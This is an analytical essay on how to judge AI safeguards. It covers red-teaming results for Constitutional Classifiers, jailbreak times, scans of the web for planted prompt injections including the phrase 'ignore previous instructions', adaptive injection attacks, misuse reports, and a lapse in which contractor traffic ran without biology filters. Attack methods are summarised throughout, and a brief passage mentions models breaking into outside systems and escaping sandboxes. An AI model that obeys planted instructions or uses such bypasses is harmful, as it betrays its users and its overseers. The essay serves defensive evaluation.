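*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces scattered through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in riddles or substitute words that made sense only alongside the question, which the classifier checking the answers was not given. These tricks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3%,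 while another lowered it to 49%.

The new design classifies the question and answer together. To save money, later versions run a lightweight check on every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that costs almost nothing to run.

The researchers compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

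| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| With a cheap first check | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

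The older design refused the most traffic and was also the easiest to break. Classifying the question and answer together roughly halved both the refusal rate and the rate of vulnerabilities. The last system refused more traffic than the one before it but had a lower rate of vulnerabilities. Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold stops more attacks and more honest users, but comparing the refusal rates of different classifiers doesn't show which is harder to break.

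The 0.05% for the final version comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifiers scored real requests without acting on them. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure was an increase in refusals per conversation, while the new one is a share of individual queries. Their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design probably accounts for a small part of the apparent improvement.

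Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. That is a good result, but one discovery is too few for a precise comparison. If the final version were as weak as the older design, and each query had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that it beats the version with a lightweight first check is weaker still, because on the same assumptions a system as weak as that version would do this well about half the time.

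The outcome also depends on who is attacking. In the reward program, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the version with a low-compute first check to answer all the questions. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Expert hours in other models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long experts take to jailbreak several companies' systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the earlier system to answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same to the later system took more than 7 hours, about forty times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. The improvement came after companies across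 the industry added several new layers of defense, including Constitutional Classifiers. Even so, the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Jailbreak times vary with the type of misuse. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A long jailbreak time for biological misuse therefore doesn't justify relaxing a filter on other content. The institute also found that more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and that robustness depended mostly on how much work a company had put into its defenses.

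In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up. The six-hour figure can't extend the comparison from 10 minutes to 7 hours because it concerns cyberattacks, a different type of misuse.

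Expert hours are also harder to interpret when software does much of the searching. In February 2026, UK AI Security Institute researchers published an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the institute's staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

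*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from the nonprofit that runs the leaderboard, reports the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, a measure that can cover both human and machine effort. With publicly documented techniques, the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5, about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

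### Using the two measurements in a decision to relax

Before a company loosens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters in 2026, it can use a shadow run to count the requests the change would unblock and red-teaming to measure how much less work a bypass would take. A change that unblocks 300 requests in every million is probably worth making if experts still need 40 hours to get through, but probably not, at least for biological weapons, if their time falls to 40 minutes.

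The share of traffic blocked cannot replace the red-teaming because it falls when a classifier becomes either more accurate or more lenient. The number of hours red-teamers need to bypass the classifier distinguishes the two cases. It is evidence about *s*, the share of attackers who succeed, and red-teamers can measure it under a policy that is not yet in force.

A single rate for all traffic can mislead even as a measure of inconvenience, because most people never ask about pathogens. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (2026) describes a report that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A company should count false positives separately for biologists and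 chemists, who may have a serious problem even when the overall rate is 0.05%.

Hours to bypass also has several weaknesses as a measure. The average of 50 hours in the public challenge covers only the four people who finished, so it is a better guide to what a talented attacker needs. Dividing all 3,700 hours by those four successes gives 925 hours each, which is a better guide to how much work a crowd does before someone gets through. Because hundreds of people were working at once, the first success still took less than a week. Afterward, anyone who received the jailbreak could have skipped most of the work.

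The measure also depends on what counts as a bypass. The software developer Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. Digital Trends reported that researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, used a looser test than requiring a universal jailbreak and got potentially dangerous answers from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. If a few answers are enough to do harm, the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak overstates the protection.

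The hours a bypass takes also don't measure how many people will try, though a slower bypass probably deters some attackers. Anthropic argued that people had limited reason to hunt for jailbreaks because its classifiers covered few topics and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. By that reasoning, loosening a filter that blocks many honest biologists could mean fewer people look for a way around it, but it would also make one easier for attackers to find.

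Finally, an attacker may not have to beat the classifier. When people attacked the strict prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Some contractors' traffic also bypassed the filter entirely for eleven months, and the hours an attacker needs to beat the classifier don't measure the risk from such traffic.

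## Prompt injection on the open web

Anthropic had to offer money to get hundreds of people to attack its weapons filters. On the open web, anyone can plant instructions for AI agents at almost no cost, but researchers who search for these instructions find few that could do serious harm. This might be because defenses are strong or because there is nothing worth stealing. A company that wants to loosen its agents' defenses needs to know which explanation is right, because attackers may later have more to gain.

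### How a planted instruction reaches an agent

When someone asks an agent to compare hotels, the agent fetches several web pages, and its software passes their text to the model along with the user's request. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that the model receives all of this as one sequence of text, with nothing to mark which parts are orders and which are only material to read. If one page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to book a particular hotel, the model may obey it, and the agent then acts with whatever access the user has given it.

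A user may never find out that a prompt injection has succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent follows them, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

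Many people besides criminals could gain from planting instructions. Website owners may want to stop AI companies from copying their work, businesses want assistants to recommend them, and job applicants want a screening system to rate them highly. Thieves want money or data, but they need an agent with access to one or the other to visit their page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint consider a browser assistant that can only summarize a low risk, and one that can send emails or make payments a high-impact target.

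### What the scans found

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many pages with such phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. After reviewing 27,860 matches, the researchers kept 12,075, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

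Site operators had planted about 81% of these instructions on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues then added 3,312 more from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted the whole collection by purpose. Some instructions fall into more than one category.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information from AI | 4,093 | 1,795 |
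| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common wording tells the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Much of this seems intended to deter programs that copy websites in bulk rather than to attack someone using an agent. The first row also includes 157 attempts to make an AI run commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

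Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each one was out of place in its document, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and a page of endless text meant to trap AI readers. A few instructions were meant to steal data, but the researchers saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Most of the instructions seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking.

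Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But the company gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) concedes that three months is too short for a historical series, but argues that the economics favor further growth.

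A newer scan covers only HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million responses for the security vendor Signals Corps. She found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. One, according to ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, tried to make the agent answer "meow". The scans covered different material and used different criteria, so the small number doesn't show that prompt injection has declined since 2025.

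Some attempts are more serious. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments, and another that steered agents toward a donation link on the payment service Stripe. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings confirm the attempts but don't show that anyone lost money. Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

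The scans are probably better at finding amateur attackers than professional ones. A professional has good reason to avoid the phrase "ignore previous instructions" because filters look for it first. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search for known phrases may miss instructions that are disguised or not in English. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media, and a site can show its hidden text only to AI agents. The counts are therefore lower bounds, and the size of the undercount is unknown.

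The instructions that the scans find seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them and had 13 models summarize the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial closed models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, because a model that produces no usable answer can't follow the planted instruction either. When the researchers supplied the full server response, models failed to produce a usable answer in 25.8% of runs, often because the input was too long.

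### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses designed for this kind of attack and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. So the defenses don't seem strong enough to explain why serious attacks are rare, at least if an attacker is willing to adapt.

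In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. An AI model played the attacker in 21 scenarios. In one, the target was an assistant that recommends whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker wrote a rebuttal containing a forged reviewer score. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered every reply, while the target started each round with no memory of earlier ones. Someone who practices on their own copy of an agent before planting a prompt injection is in roughly the same position as this attacker.

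In the first round, the attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and the rates were still rising when the researchers stopped. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

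More attempts would produce more successes even if the attacker learned nothing, so the researchers used three scenarios to separate the effect of learning from that of persistence. In this small sample, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none.

The averages also hide weak spots. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.9% of its battles overall, but lost 9 of 15 in a scenario where it had to protect an earlier user's password, and 30 of 60 when the researchers repeated that scenario. A real attacker would concentrate on such a weakness. But some of the successful attacks would do little harm in practice. The agents had no working tools, and 30 of the 108 successful attacks came from a scenario in which the attacker only had to get a referral code into a drafted reply, which could be a reply to the attacker's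 own message.

### Rates per attempt and per target

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies in 44 simulated deployments. They succeeded more than 62,000 times (about 3.4% of attempts). But they repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation the contest targeted.

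These results are compatible because the attackers tried so many times. If every model faced every deployment, there were 968 pairings, with an average of about 1,860 attempts and 64 successes each. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 3.4%, an attacker has about an even chance of success after 20 attempts and a 97% chance after 100. These figures are only a rough guide because the real odds vary with the attacker's skill and the target. Still, a company could truthfully report that its agent stops more than 96% of attacks even when almost anyone could break it in an afternoon.

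The contest included both direct attacks by the user and instructions hidden in outside material. The hidden instructions, which matter most on the open web, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Zou and colleagues then collected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. For most of the models, ten tries per behavior were enough to cause violations on nearly all of the behaviors, so attackers who have a collection of old successes don't need to start from scratch.

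In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attempts succeeded less often against newer models. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user. They made 271,588 attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models failed at least once, although some withstood every attempt in some scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. They had more information than a real attacker usually would, including the full conversation and the exact action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

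Even the 0.5% could be misleading about a planted web page, because it comes from people still searching for a text that works. A careful attacker would search in private and plant only the text that worked. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles, 67% of the trials against the same model succeeded again, compared with only 12% against a different model. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of practice attempts to find a text that works on most agents of one type that read it, but public scans would show at most one more suspicious page.

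Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because an attacker only has to find the attacks it misses. This judgment is too harsh when the attacks are pranks and crude templates, which make up most of what the scans found, but it is much closer to the truth when an attacker can practice against the filter.

### A low count while agents gain more access

Developers don't claim to have solved the problem. Google wrote in an earlier post, which Willison quotes, that "a single silver bullet defense is not expected to solve this problem entirely". In the blog post *Indirect Prompt Injection*, h-ludens reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully "solved". Dziemian and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, found every model they tested vulnerable.

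Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It says these attacks used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. In the earlier formula, *N* is the number of people who would misuse an unguarded system. It may be small today because the reward is small, and it can grow even if the company's defenses stay the same.

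A hypothetical company's browser agent asks the user to confirm every payment. Users find this tiresome, and the company has never recorded a theft. That record would be a poor reason to remove the confirmation. The confirmation limits what a thief can get from a hijacked agent, which may be part of why thieves have stayed away, and the tests give little reason to think that the other defenses would stop thieves who tried.

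The low count is a better reason to use lighter filters on an agent that only summarizes public pages and can't access the user's accounts. A successful attack there would usually produce a bad summary, and most of the planted instructions now on the web wouldn't do even that. The company could also postpone an expensive protection against a method that nobody seems to be using yet, as long as it could add it quickly. But it should reconsider both decisions whenever it gives the agent a new power, such as sending email, because the old count was made when attackers had less to gain.

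Dangerous attempts should also be counted separately. If the 13 instructions aimed at stealing data became 130, the total that Khodayari and colleagues found would rise by less than 1%. The total also changes slowly, because planted instructions tend to stay up. Where the researchers could find a copy of an affected page from a year earlier, it already contained an injection about two-thirds of the time.

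## Misuse reports that find no cases on the best-guarded models

AI companies can see attacks on their own systems that a scan of public web pages would miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage against Ukraine, fake news sites, surveillance of dissidents and work on guided rockets. The people responsible used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model.

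The absence of reported misuse cases on Fable could mean that hardly anyone tries to misuse it or that its safeguards work. People who want looser safeguards could cite the first explanation, and those who want to keep them could cite the second. The record is consistent with both, and with a few other explanations.

### Why Fable and Mythos might be missing

The best evidence that safeguards kept misuse off Fable seems to be the exceptional case of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, which tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing its own GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards degraded these attacks until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. So the safeguards worked on Fable, but the misuse continued on other models and no longer appeared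 in Fable's record.

A biology case is less clear. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, using only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher onto these weaker ones. That is plausible, but people can also stay on an old model because of habit or price, and Anthropic doesn't mention this researcher trying a stronger one. Other people in the report probably didn't need Fable. One company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, which takes fluent small talk rather than expert knowledge of software flaws.

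Timing also explains some of the absence. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026). The US government then imposed export controls that forced the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of the month (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Fable was therefore available for less than a third of the period the misuse report covers. Four of the five biology cases came to light in May, before Fable's release, so its absence from those four is not evidence that its safeguards worked.

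Mythos has been open only to selected organizations since Anthropic introduced a preview version in April 2026, so most attackers had no way to reach it. A Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. A count of misuse on that unreleased model would be zero, even though the access rules may have prevented a great deal of misuse.

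Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. One platform in its report used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of requests. An Iranian malware developer split projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective against the pieces. Anthropic first learned of two of the influence operations from OpenAI and a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

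A different search by Anthropic shows how a count can come out too low. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These incidents concerned the models' own behavior rather than misuse by customers, but the second scan made the low count much more credible. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for how much Fable traffic it searched for misuse.

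Anthropic also doesn't explain which model a misuse case counts against when one model blocks a request and another answers it. When Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an Opus model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5 also passed blocked requests to a weaker model. Someone who went to Fable for help with an attack could therefore have received the answers from Opus.

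### The prevention paradox

If Fable's safeguards are the main reason for its clean record, people could conclude from that record that the safeguards are unnecessary. This is known as the prevention paradox.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used the term in 1981 to mean that a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering little to each person who takes part. If a million people eat less salt, some will avoid a heart attack, but most would never have had one. Some writers call the sense used here the "preparedness paradox". Their usual example is the Year 2000 computer bug, which caused few serious failures after years of repairs, so many people thought the repairs had been a waste.

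Malaria shows what can happen when a successful defense weakens. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen et al., 2012) reviewed 75 resurgences in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s. Its sources attributed 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programs, most often because of a lack of resources. Malaria had become rare in these places, but the mosquitoes and climate that let it spread were still there.

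Cohen and colleagues looked for resurgences, so their figures don't show how often countries relaxed malaria control without one. The sources also attributed 44 of the 75 resurgences partly to conditions that made malaria easier to transmit, and 24 partly to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Still, a health ministry that took a low case count as proof that it could stop spraying would have been repeating a mistake many others had made.

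### Why a record of zero barely changes the odds

A small calculation shows how little a clean record can reveal. Suppose a company finds no misuse on its best-guarded model. Perhaps few people would attack the model even without its safeguard, or perhaps many would and the safeguard suppresses them. Say that a record of zero has a probability of 0.95 if few people would attack and 0.90 if the safeguard suppresses many. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and by Bayes's rule

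odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A company that started at even odds would end up about 51% confident that few people would attack, which is hardly a change.

These probabilities can come from very different situations. In the table, everyone who tries has a 2% chance of success, and the company's monitors catch 10% of the successes, so each person who tries has a 0.2% chance of being recorded as a case.

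| | Few would attack | The safeguard suppresses many |
|---|---|---|
| Would misuse an unguarded model | 25 | 1,000 |
| Try now | 25 | 50 |
| Recorded cases expected | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance of recording none | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Successes with no safeguard, if all try and succeed | 25 | 1,000 |

Removing the safeguard could be forty times worse in one situation than in the other, but the company would probably find no cases in either. Waiting for more reports wouldn't help much, because it would take 43 independent periods with no cases to reach odds of 10 to 1 that few people would attack. With a report every eight months, that is more than 28 years, and both the models and the attackers would change in that time.

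An empty record is evidence against some possibilities. If 1,000 people were attacking the model now and half of them were succeeding, monitors that caught 10% of successes would record about 50 cases, and recording none would be almost impossible. But if the monitors caught only one success in a thousand, there would still be about a 61% chance of recording none. So zero cases can be good evidence that a safeguard is holding, provided the company has tested its monitors. It is much weaker evidence about how many people would attack the model if the company removed the safeguard.

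### How a case gets into a report

A misuse report includes only cases that someone noticed, investigators worked out, and the company decided to publish, so its numbers are not rates. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its nine influence operations and five biology cases therefore don't show which kind of misuse is more common. An unremarkable case on Fable, such as a single phishing email, might have been left out. In the section on cyber operations, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but this could refer either to the published cases or to everything its investigators examined.

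Even a much larger collection has this problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

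The 832 accounts are only some of those the company banned. Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to match to the catalog, which probably favors people who did a lot through Claude over people who asked a few well-chosen questions. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Attackers may well prefer it, but an agent that carries out long tasks also leaves investigators more to describe. The study ended before Anthropic released Mythos Preview or Fable, so it can't help explain why those models are missing from the later report.

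Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary for a wider audience, gives the same figures without that caveat.

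For better detection alone to explain the rise, the company would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That would be a large improvement in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But a smaller improvement could account for a good part of it, and the published figures don't show how much.

Reports also overrepresent careless people. In October 2026 OpenAI described covert influence campaigns from Russia and Iran. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told the station that this shortcut helped get them caught. An operator who used the chatbot only to translate a few paragraphs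 would have been much harder to spot. Similarly, the operators in Anthropic's Iranian cases used VPNs to hide their locations but then named their institutions in conversation.

OpenAI got much of its information about what the campaign had achieved from the same internal reports, which were unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely take credit. OpenAI could confirm only some of the operators' claims and did not disclose how many accounts it had banned. An outsider could not work out a rate of misuse from this or tell whether it was rising.

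### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Blocked attempts are more informative than successes, because they show attempted misuse that a record of successes would leave out. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its services.

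However, the number of blocks is a poor measure of how many people are attacking, since it depends on the classifier. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. If so, most of the missing blocks were probably false positives. To estimate real attempts, a company would have to review a random sample of blocked requests and judge how many were malicious. Even a perfect log would omit deterred attackers, so it would show about 25 blocked attackers in one situation in the table above and 49 in the other, a much smaller difference than the one the company cares about.

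Activity on less-guarded models can reveal some of the people who are missing from that log. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Opus models between May and July 2026 to distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba. It is hard to believe that few companies would want to distill a more capable model. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of finding this much misuse on its other models if few people would attack the guarded one, and an 80% chance if the safeguard is suppressing many attacks. Combined with the empty record, this finding would move even odds to about 88% in favor of suppression. Nearly all of that information would come from the less-guarded models.

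But people who misuse Opus may be satisfied with it and not move to Fable even if Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards, so evidence of why they chose a model is more useful than a count of misuse cases. Zhipu's employees had wanted Fable and left because of its safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its developer came back and set it up to send biology requests to more permissive models. The developer's software test failed if a request that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. These people might well return if the safeguards became weaker. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, because Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its five cases meant harm.

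The most direct method is to vary the safeguard deliberately. A company could narrow the safety margin for a random 5% of accounts, monitor all accounts in the same way, and compare attempts between the two groups. If the safeguard in the table deters 1,000 people from trying, about 50 of them would be in the group with the narrower margin, and all 50 might try once they learned of the change. If few people would attack, only one or two in that group would try.

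Attackers could spoil the comparison, though. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to another set when Anthropic banned them. A group with that many accounts could find the ones with the weaker filter and send all its requests through them, which would make the change look more dangerous than it was. If nobody noticed the change, the trial would not measure deterrence at all. A company might accept these problems when testing a filter against spam or crude phishing, but it could hardly justify the same trial with a filter against biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be a disaster.

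## Eleven months of contractor traffic without biology filters

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters accidentally didn't run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. When the company later searched the transcripts, it found no clear misuse. A company could hardly justify switching off such a filter for randomly chosen users as an experiment. Because no filter was there to block misuse, this record looks like much better evidence that the filter was unnecessary than a clean record on a filtered model would be.

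### How the filters came to be off

Contractors talk to a model and rate its answers on what Anthropic calls its human feedback platforms. Anthropic first released models protected by its biology classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes extensively from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, reports that the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, and the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

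The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. The classifier log for these platforms would have been empty no matter what the contractors were asking. In the earlier formula, removing the filter also pushed *r*, the share of misuse that the company detects, close to zero.

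Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, considered whether people with limited resources might use its models to get known types of chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections, but about 50,000 more people were exempt, and outside vendors had vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says that the screening at many of those vendors could not have kept out even the people with limited resources considered in the February report. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for February to "low".

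The August report also raised a separate rating, for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to the contractors.

### The search through old transcripts

Because there was no log to consult, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent and flag harmful biological content. The search would have missed any transcripts the company hadn't kept, since ai.rud.is describes the material as "retained transcripts". Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

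Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

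Contractors on the same platforms caused a second incident, this time deliberately. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the contractors probably didn't use the key for biological weapons, and would worry far more that they used it for distillation.

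### What zero cases among 50,000 people can rule out

Finding no cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. Suppose that each person has the same independent chance *p* of being a misuser whom the review would find. Then

chance of finding none among *n* people = (1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So if a search of *n* people finds no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50,000 contractors, it gives 3/50,000, or 60 per million. If the true rate were higher than that, a search that caught every case would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none.

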